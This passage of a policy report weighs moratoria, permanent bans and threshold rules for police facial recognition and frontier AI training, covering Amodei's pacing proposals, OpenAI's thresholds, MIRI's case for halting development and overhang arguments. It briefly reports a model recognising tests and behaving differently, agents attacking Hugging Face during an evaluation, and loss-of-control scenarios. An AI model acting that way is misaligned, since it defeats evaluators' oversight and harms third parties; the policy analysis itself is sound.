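The fourth and fifth principles both restrict development, but the restrictions would end in different ways. The fourth principle's wait is a short moratorium that expires after a set time unless the agency acts. The company may then use the new model to develop the next one, whatever the evaluators have found. Under the fifth principle, the restriction lasts until the company meets a standard. Congress would have to decide whether the company needs the agency's approval before proceeding or may proceed unless the agency stops it.

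Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). In the example above, adding two months to each four-month cycle would let the researchers keep up, because a new model would arrive every six months. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, since a company could keep building the next model with its staff and older models during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, called the proposed waits "too fast". He said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

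Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that only the first reason depends on others continuing to develop AI. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement with the company.

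A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's reply, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Below it, development would go through a series of capability thresholds. To pass each one, a developer would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place". At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

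To place the thresholds, they favour a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N pieces, each a word or part of one, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely continuations. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A threshold would therefore be a value that developers may not go below without the required safeguards.

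Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so two developers can get different results for equally capable models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that comparisons between laboratories are difficult and that perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from having a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within a permitted limit while making its model much better at planning a cyberattack. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from its internal code.

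Altman and Brockman do not say who would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement, but they propose no role for a regulator and no penalty for going ahead regardless. Amodei's proposal is more complete because it gives these decisions to a public agency that could overrule a company. If developers judged one another under OpenAI's plan, each would have a commercial reason to be strict with its rivals, and perhaps a stronger reason to be lenient in case its own model was judged next.

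### Who would gain

Critics of these proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it by spreading fear. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". Alberto quotes this charge in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which it did on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion.

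The suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leading companies has some basis, because if everyone slows by the same amount, the companies in front stay in front. Amodei himself promotes coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Without that assurance they would have little reason to take part, but a challenger hoping to overtake them would call it protection from competition.

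Anthropic's proposals would exempt smaller developers, which weakens the usual accusation that large companies want expensive rules in order to crush small ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework for regulating frontier AI that Anthropic published in June. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok defends the company on other grounds. He argues that regulatory capture normally happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI rules is public and most people are already wary of the industry.

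The worry that companies will support weak rules to keep out strong ones is harder to dismiss. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, makes this case in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. She welcomes a slowdown but suspects that the September plan was meant to forestall regulation, and she asks who would choose the embedded evaluators. She argues that a government would dispel the mistrust if it called the pause itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue "dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

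Amodei's reply is in his November proposal, where he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply with it should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted protection from stricter rules would be unlikely to ask for either provision.

Anthropic had lobbied in the opposite direction a few weeks earlier. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic danger. After the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise it. Bullock thought the November essay was very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation.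 To test this, he proposed that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### The position in Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither a pause nor Amodei's principles. The federal measures in place relied on cooperation. In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the leading companies, recommends steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight.

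Sanders and Casar's bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will take control in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat, want the Democrats to make the bill a top priority. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

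Trump remains opposed. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a pause would need many Republican votes as well as a united Democratic Party.

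## The case for a permanent ban instead

Bachelet and the signatories of the 2023 letter both accepted that the activity they wanted to suspend might one day resume. Some people who share their fears think this concedes too much. A condition for lifting a moratorium makes sense only if some change by the police or the developers could make the activity acceptable. Supporters of a permanent ban doubt that any change could, or expect the safeguards to weaken once the activity resumes. Some of them would still accept a lifting condition, even though they write as if they would reject all of them.

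### Why rules on facial recognition might erode

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, want facial recognition banned outright. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they call it "a menace disguised as a gift". People welcome it because it replaces passwords, sorts family photographs and might help find missing people, but as it spreads, governments gain a powerful means of control.

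Part of the danger comes from faces themselves, which Selinger and Hartzog (2020) compare with fingerprints in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*. A camera can capture a whole crowd from far away, and hiding one's face looks more suspicious than covering one's hands. The authorities also already have the photographs. The FBI could search about 640 million, including driving licence and passport photos, but held only 145 million fingerprint records.

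Hartzog and his co-authors explain in a later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, why they expect legal limits to fail. People in public used to have some obscurity because identifying a stranger took too much trouble, but software makes it easy. Harmless uses then accustom people to being recognised, so they object less to the next use. American law gives them little basis for objecting, since the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches has not traditionally covered what people willingly show in public. The Supreme Court began to move away from that view in a 2018 case, but Selinger and Hartzog doubted that courts would set comprehensive limits.

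Suppose a country ends its moratorium on station cameras under a law that restricts the watchlist to people wanted for murder. Two years later a minister asks to add missing children, then people wanted for burglary, then people banned from football grounds. The cameras already scan every passenger, so each addition seems to make little difference to the public. After ten years the list contains thousands of people whom the original law excluded. The police had to meet the condition for lifting the moratorium only once, when they restarted the cameras, so it did not prevent the later additions.

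The claim that limits on facial recognition will erode is a prediction, and governments have kept some dangerous powers within limits. Selinger and Hartzog themselves ask why facial recognition has no federal rules comparable to those for wiretaps, which would also be very useful to an oppressive government. They could answer that each wiretap takes some effort, while a camera scans everyone with almost no extra effort. A legislature could repeal a ban, just as it could widen a watchlist, but repeal is a single, visible decision, and under a ban the police would have no installed system to expand.

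### Why greater accuracy might make things worse

Many complaints about facial recognition concern its mistakes. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for robbery after the software contributed to a mistaken identification. They arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours. Engineers can make such errors rarer, but Hartzog, quoted in the Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial Recognition Technology*, calls the technology "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

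Selinger and Hartzog think that officials would find perfectly accurate facial recognition irresistible and use it more often. People might then avoid protests or places of worship for fear of ending up on a list. Williams said that even if the technology became accurate, he wouldn't want his daughters' faces in a government database. According to written testimony published by House Oversight Committee Democrats, employers, landlords and the police usually use facial recognition on people with less power than themselves, so racial profiling is likely to get worse.

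Errors also limit how many people the police can look for. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because the software has more faces to confuse with a passenger's. Suppose the station system in the earlier example, which gives ten false alerts a day, has 1,000 names on its list. With 100,000 names it would give roughly 1,000 a day, probably more than the officers could follow up. If engineers made the software a hundred times less likely to confuse two faces, the police could use the longer list and still get about ten false alerts a day. A moratorium that ended once the software was accurate enough would therefore end just as mass surveillance became practical.

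Bachelet's conditions partly address this objection, because they require privacy laws and oversight as well as accuracy, and those laws could keep the watchlist short. The accuracy argument justifies a permanent ban only when combined with the prediction that the laws would weaken over time.

Hartzog and Selinger reject any condition for lifting a ban on facial recognition. They see no future in which people are, on the whole, better off with the technology. In *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, Hartzog describes it as so pernicious that regulation cannot adequately protect people. He and Selinger even opposed using it to fight COVID-19, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Don’t Use Face Recognition to Fight COVID* reports. European data protection authorities have also called for a general ban on it in public places.

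Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, takes a slightly softer position that leaves room for narrow exceptions. Plutonium has a few tightly controlled uses, such as powering instruments on space probes, and Stark wants controls on facial recognition as strict as those on nuclear waste. Unlike a lifting condition, an exception allows one use while the prohibition on everything else continues.

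### Stopping frontier AI for decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI. He declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month moratorium, though he thought the moratorium would be better than none. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) noted that it took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to that year's systems, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Six months would then be about a sixtieth of the time needed. The analogy is rough, since the two problems need not take similar amounts of time.

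His other objection doesn't depend on the estimate. Researchers usually learn from their failures, but he expects the first serious failure with superhuman AI to kill everyone. He therefore wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", with a limit on training compute that governments would lower as algorithms improved. If he could write the laws himself, he might make one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology. An indefinite moratorium has no set end date, but it isn't necessarily permanent. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not ready, without defining what would make it ready.

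He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give a fuller argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's central claim is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Soares would stop nearly all AI research and development. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, one of the book's online resources, covers the production of AI chips, their use in large training runs, and research into better algorithms. Governments could outlaw publishing some of that research.

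Safety research could make a moratorium easier to break, which is a problem for anyone who wants a pause to last until that research succeeds. Studying existing models might eventually let engineers build AI they understand. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that, long before then, researchers will understand enough to make AI much more efficient but not enough to make it safe.

Yet they do not want the prohibition to last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another of the online resources, they predict that someone would eventually find a much cheaper way to build AI or get around the ban. They also want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. Their preferred way out of the ban is to use biotechnology to make people far more intelligent, until researchers can build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. If such researchers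 predicted that a project would finish on time and within budget, for example, they would be right.

By this report's definitions, Yudkowsky and Soares want a conditional moratorium. The condition concerns the people who build AI, so no developer could meet it by testing a model. It would also be hard to judge, because ordinary people would have to decide whether the enhanced researchers were right about something nobody else could check. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty proposal, Scher (2025) gives a more familiar reason for the halt, which is to gain time to develop safe ways of working with AI.

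### Aguirre's closed gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would prohibit less. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would prohibit AGI and superintelligence but allow AI tools that lack at least one of these properties. Companies could still build a program that plays Go better than any human, for example, because it is narrow.

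To enforce this, governments would prohibit any AI whose training and use took a total of more than 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used by March 2025. They would also limit how fast a system could run. Developers of AI that combined all three properties would need a licence to build it and would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been negligent. Developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety before development began. Aguirre wants each guarantee to include a probability and the reasoning behind it.

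His argument resembles the one about accurate facial recognition. Even if researchers could make a superintelligence do exactly what its owner wanted, the owner might use it to dominate everyone else, or a rival country might go to war to prevent that. He also thinks it is risky to build such a system first and decide afterwards whether it is too dangerous. By then its developer would have spent a huge amount of money and be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone might steal it.

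Even so, Aguirre allows at the end of *Keep the Future Human* that humanity may later choose to go further "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue". This is close to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and has the same weakness, since he does not specify what would make the dialogue meaningful. His limit on compute would also need regular changes. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same happened with frontier AI, a developer could match a 10^27 FLOP system with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP after three years.

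### What a permanent ban has to prove

A permanent ban is much harder to justify than a moratorium, because its supporters need to show that no future safeguards could be adequate, not just that present ones are inadequate. Hartzog and Selinger's evidence comes mainly from the United States, where they found large gaps in the law, so it supports a ban more strongly there than in a country whose courts have enforced narrow limits on surveillance for decades.

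The evidence about superintelligence is less direct, because nobody has built one. Lawfare's reviewer judged the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and identified three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their title expresses complete certainty, though they consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

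People can support a suspension without being as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone. The reviewer in *Book Review* is less sure, but agrees that building it "under anything like current conditions" would be unwise, which is an argument for waiting until conditions change. How far governments should go to enforce the wait depends on how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky would have them destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this followed from his near-certainty of disaster, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the risk below 20%.

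A ban could also prevent real benefits. Project Ploughshares' *The “plutonium of AI”* reports that London's Metropolitan Police claim facial recognition makes their work more effective. Hartzog and Selinger could still be right that people are worse off overall, even if the technology helps rescue a few children. But to defend a total ban, they also have to show that no narrower rule could allow the rescues and prevent the abuse, which again depends on whether such a rule would last.

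Aguirre accepts that without AGI some cures will come later, and calls this "a real cost". He expects AI tools to provide most of the benefits anyway. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He also argues that if humanity waits, "almost everyone" can still enjoy the benefits, while a disaster would end them for good. The exceptions would include people who die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have helped cure. His argument is a good reason for a long delay if the danger is large, but not for continuing the prohibition once AGI can be built safely.

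### Settling for a moratorium

A moratorium can attract people who object only to present risks. In a parliament of 100, for example, 30 members might want a permanent ban on facial recognition, 30 might object to its errors and the lack of a law governing it, and 40 might want the police to use it. A ban would then get 30 votes and a moratorium 60. Herzog and Parson think this wider support is why people who object on principle ask for a moratorium. These opponents may treat it as a ban in practice, or hope that opinion will move their way while it lasts and let them make it permanent. It also gives them a visible success to rally supporters around.

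The alliance is likely to split once the safeguards improve. Suppose after two years the parliament has passed a strict law and independent tests find few errors. The thirty members who worried about those problems now vote to restart, and the moratorium loses by 70 votes to 30. Those who wanted a ban can delay this by disputing the tests or demanding further conditions. This is consistent with their view, because they never thought better tests would make the surveillance acceptable. Their former allies may feel misled, and the police will have less reason to cooperate with the next moratorium.

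Expert assessments don't settle such disputes when they don't address what people disagree about. Herzog and Parson describe a panel on human cloning that focused on health risks to cloned people, although the main objections were moral. A report on the error rates of police cameras would also fail to address Hartzog and Selinger's objection.

Selinger and Hartzog supported both a ban and a moratorium. After arguing that the police should never use facial recognition, they endorsed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020 as "the best approach". The bill would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some funding from state and local police forces without moratoria of their own. Yudkowsky was less willing to compromise, because he worried that people who had just learned of the danger would believe six months could fix it.

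Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence because of its consequences, so they are not opponents on principle in Herzog and Parson's sense, but they would probably act like such opponents in a dispute over ending a pause. If a developer's newest model passed every safety test, people worried about today's models might agree to let training resume. Yudkowsky and Soares would still refuse, because they don't believe tests on weaker systems can show how the first superhuman one will behave.

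## The case for regulating without a moratorium

From its first day, a moratorium withholds a technology's benefits, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. The police find fewer of the people they are looking for, and patients may wait longer for drugs that AI could have helped to design. Opponents of moratoria would let the activity continue and correct its faults along the way, and many of them want strict rules.

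### What the police say they have gained

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that live cameras led to 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that the force now counts over 3,000 arrests since 2024 and says more than 2,000 of those people later appeared in court.

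The best-documented case is Croydon, in south London, where the police kept live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street from October 2025 to March 2026. They switched the cameras on only when officers were present. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, during which more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras. Crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier.

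The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years after a 2004 assault, so ordinary policing had failed to catch her. Another suspect was wanted for a rape in November, at most a few months earlier, and detectives might well have found him anyway. The force doesn't estimate how many of the 173 people it would have caught without the cameras.

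Answering that question requires a comparison with similar places or days without the cameras. The police could run the cameras on randomly chosen days, send out the same number of officers with photographs on the other days, and compare the arrests. They would also need to count the officers' time. If a dozen officers attend each operation, one arrest every 35 minutes works out at seven officer-hours per arrest. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complains that the published figures leave out these hours.

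The fall in crime is weaker evidence than the arrests. The cameras could have reduced crime in Croydon by only about half a percentage point if crime also fell by 10 per cent in a similar town centre without cameras, but by about 15 points if crime there rose by 5 per cent. The police also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve anyway.

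A trial at London railway stations shows how much the results depend on where the cameras are and who is on the watchlist. Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces, slightly more than in Croydon, and made no arrests from alerts. The trial cost over £320,000 and produced one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The force said it had deliberately started with a limited watchlist.

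Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared earlier police trials of facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice, and concluded that none had produced clear evidence of real-world benefits. In the British trials, the police could not count the wanted people whom the cameras missed. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports the Metropolitan Police's reply that its early testing had been limited and that its results improved with experience.

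Some American research does use comparisons. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, a 2025 study of 268 cities, uses differences in when police forces adopted the software. It links adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, but not to wider racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. A student thesis by Gao compares Chicago with Milwaukee and finds a link between the software and vehicle theft, but none with homicide, robbery or assault. American police mostly use the software to identify suspects from stored pictures, so neither result is direct evidence about live cameras.

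Jane Bambauer, a law professor, thinks that most criticisms of police facial recognition fail when one asks "Compared to what?" Policing without it also invades privacy and produces racially biased mistakes. An officer who expects the software to find a fleeing suspect later may also be less likely to use force. It is fair to ask her question of people who want a ban, and equally fair to ask it of a police force that counts arrests without comparing them with anything.

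### Changing the rules while the cameras run

The Metropolitan Police maintain that their use of live facial recognition is already lawful and proportionate. The *Bridges* case supports the view that existing law can correct abuses without a moratorium. In that case, the Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for having no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could operate. In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy. It allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be. Senior officers must authorise each operation and consider whether it could deter people from protesting.

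Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in court. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge earlier in 2024, after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, and had threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still left officers too much discretion, but the High Court disagreed and dismissed their claim in April 2026, as its *Press Summary* (2026) explains.

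The judgment gives only limited support to the case for regulating without a moratorium, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and the judges declined to consider whether facial recognition is a good policing tool. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The force can also rewrite the policy, because the policy is its own.

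The British government no longer thinks the existing rules on police facial recognition are enough. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes them as "a vast patchwork system". The government plans a specific law, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. It does not plan to suspend police use of the technology in the meantime, and has paid to triple the number of camera vans.

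Big Brother Watch wants all police use halted at least until safeguards exist. Since both sides now want a law, they disagree mainly about the period before Parliament passes one. At the 2025 rate, each year of a halt would mean 4.2 million fewer scans by the Metropolitan Police and roughly 1,100 fewer arrests, minus any that officers would make anyway. The 2025 figures work out to about 3,800 scans per arrest. Hartzog and Selinger would add that every year of use makes the cameras harder to remove later.

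### What a pause in training would cost

The benefits of frontier AI are more speculative than the benefit of an arrest, but potentially much larger. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong* that people could miss out on these benefits if a pause came too early. But it thinks the danger is already great enough to justify one, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline will fall on the earliest possible date.

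This advice leaves out the harm of acting too soon. Suppose that advanced AI would save two million lives a year through better medicine. On a simple count of expected lives, a one-year pause would then save more than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than one in 4,000. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will expect a pause to meet that threshold if it reduces the risk at all. The more important objections are therefore that a pause would not reduce the risk, or would increase it.

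A moratorium can fail if rivals keep developing the technology. If American companies were a year ahead of Chinese ones and paused alone for 18 months, they would restart about six months behind. The gap might be smaller in practice, since Chinese developers probably learn something from American models. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. President Trump also rejects one, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that his administration will only encourage superintelligence.

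Supporters of a pause reply that most of them want rivals to stop too, under an agreement that each side can check. This answers the objection only if inspectors can detect secret training, which Clark and Favaro expect to be harder than counting missile silos. Yudkowsky and Soares make the more basic point that if nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first. The argument about rivals therefore depends on the leading developer being able to control what it builds, as Amodei believes it can.

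Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". He was responding to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt the construction of data centres, which he expects would crash the AI market. A crash would also hurt people who have nothing to do with frontier training. But halting construction would partly prevent another problem that opponents of a pause often raise.

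### The overhang argument

Frontier models improve mainly because developers use more computing power and better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. A pause in training stops developers from using these in new models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, a developer can use all of this accumulated potential, called an overhang, in one training run.

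If the computing power available to a developer grows by a factor h each year, and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor a, then after a pause of t years the first new model can use

(h × a)^t

times as much effective computation as the last one. Effective computation means training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If h and a are both 2, a two-year pause produces a sixteenfold jump. Without the pause, developers might have covered the same distance in four doublings, and people would have had six months to notice the problems of each model before the next arrived.

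The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make a sudden advance in AI more likely. She also thought safety researchers would learn less during a pause, because they need to test their ideas on increasingly capable models.

The jump takes developers only to where they would have been without the pause. They arrive there suddenly, but everyone else has had two more years to prepare. The formula may also overstate the overhang, because companies buy many of their chips for training and researchers discover better algorithms partly by training large models. If a pause cut the yearly gain from algorithms from 2 to 1.2, the jump after two years would be about sixfold. Some jump would remain because companies would still buy chips to serve customers.

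Governments could also design a pause to limit the overhang. Little overhang could build up under Yudkowsky and Soares's restrictions on chips and research. Alternatively, a regulator could let developers resume in steps. Each model could use twice the effective computation of the last, and the regulator would review it before allowing the next. The unused chips would still tempt a company or government to break the rules and take all the steps at once.

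A longer pause creates a larger overhang. At the growth rates above, the six months requested in the 2023 letter would have produced only a doubling, which developers achieve with an ordinary new model. The overhang argument is much stronger against a pause that lasts for years, covers only training and ends on a fixed date.

### Stopping when tests find danger

Some people accept that AI developers may have to stop eventually but oppose pausing now. In *AI pause*, Katja Grace lists their usual reasons: today's models are not dangerous, better models would help safety research during a later pause, and the public may tolerate only one pause. She finds all of these reasons questionable and would pause as soon as possible.

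Under a rule based on capability thresholds, a developer must add safeguards or stop once tests show that its model has reached a set level of dangerous ability. For example, the developer might test whether the model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the model can, the developer stops until it can prevent people from stealing or misusing the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. It presented them as a middle ground between people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. The two groups could agree to measure the dangers instead of arguing about how likely they were.

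Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case in *We're not ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He thought advanced AI posed enormous risks, and he would have preferred a worldwide pause that also covered hardware and algorithms if everyone had shared his views. Since they did not, he supported threshold rules as a compromise that more people could accept, and to establish that some conditions would justify a pause.

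A threshold rule works as a compromise because people disagree about how soon it will stop training. Someone who thinks dangerous models are a year away expects the rule to stop training soon, while someone who thinks they are 30 years away expects it to require little more than tests until then. Both can vote for the rule, although only the first would vote for an immediate pause.

The main objection is that the danger may appear before a test detects it. Testers can miss an ability that users later bring out with better instructions or tools. A model may also recognise a test, as Astra often could, and behave differently. Some harm can even happen before a test is complete, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

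Developers can allow for test errors and for progress between tests by stopping early. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some scale, tests can underestimate it by 10, and models gain up to 10 points between tests. The developer then has to stop at a measured score of 60. If the tests might be wrong by 30 points, it has to stop at 40, which today's models may already have passed. The less people trust the tests, the closer the rule comes to an immediate pause, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how large the margin should be.

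A threshold rule also lets developers continue until a test shows danger, whereas a moratorium requires them to show that it is safe to resume. Gaps in the evidence therefore work in developers' favour under a threshold rule. Most existing thresholds are in companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite.

### Checkpoints and exits

*Technology Governance*, an article by Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues first published in *Science* in 2016, defends a form of precaution between a moratorium and business as usual. Supporters of precaution often say it essentially means requiring more evaluation before anyone uses a technology, while critics dismiss it as panic about unproven risks. Kaebnick and colleagues think precaution can be compatible with support for science. They want research to proceed, with points along the way where it can be reviewed or stopped, rather than be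 halted outright.

Gene drives are one example of a technology that could be regulated in stages. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Scientists hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry disease, but might be unable to recall one after release. A staged programme could begin in sealed cages and move to an isolated island only if the results were good. Unlike under a threshold rule, researchers would need good evidence to advance at every stage, even if no test had found any danger.

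Amodei's proposed wait between frontier models is a weaker checkpoint because it can end before anyone has good evidence. AI in its early stages is also harder to contain than caged mosquitoes, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

A checkpoint is useful only if a bad result can stop the programme. After the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police kept the cameras in regular use and planned more for the West End. The British Transport Police extended their trial to the London Underground in August 2026, after six months in which no alert led to an arrest.

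## Suspending a use or suspending development

Bachelet asked states to suspend the sale and use of systems that already existed, while the 2023 letter asked laboratories not to create the next ones. A moratorium on use stops people from using an existing technology, whereas a moratorium on development stops them from making it or a stronger version. The choice affects whom the moratorium has to bind, how anyone would notice a breach, what people can undo later and how much useful work stops.

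### Police stations and data centres

One country can suspend a use by itself. If British police switched off their live cameras, they would stop scanning passengers' faces in London, even if police in Paris carried on. A use may also have few users. Clearview AI is an American company that sells searches of an enormous database of faces. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that the company told a British court in October 2026 that it had 236 clients, all in law enforcement, defence or national security.

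Few companies can train a frontier model, but a development moratorium has to bind all of them at once, because a single developer left out could build a dangerous model and put people everywhere at risk. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that a halt would have to be worldwide and open to inspection by rival states.

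Some breaches of a use moratorium, such as driving a camera van, would be obvious, but nobody outside a police station can see an officer search stored photographs. Police forces and other organisations in Canada had 48 accounts with Clearview, including free trials, and regulators began to investigate only after press reports in early 2020. A frontier training run is harder to hide, because it may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres. But an inspector can't tell from outside a data centre whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into their military sites.

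When a moratorium on police use of facial recognition ends, the police still have the cameras, software and trained officers. They can restart the same day, whether the moratorium ended because the safeguards were ready or because a new government let it expire. When a moratorium on developing AI models ends, a company still has to train the model, which takes time. However, if computing power and better algorithms have accumulated during the pause (an "overhang"), the company may recover much of the delayed progress in one training run.

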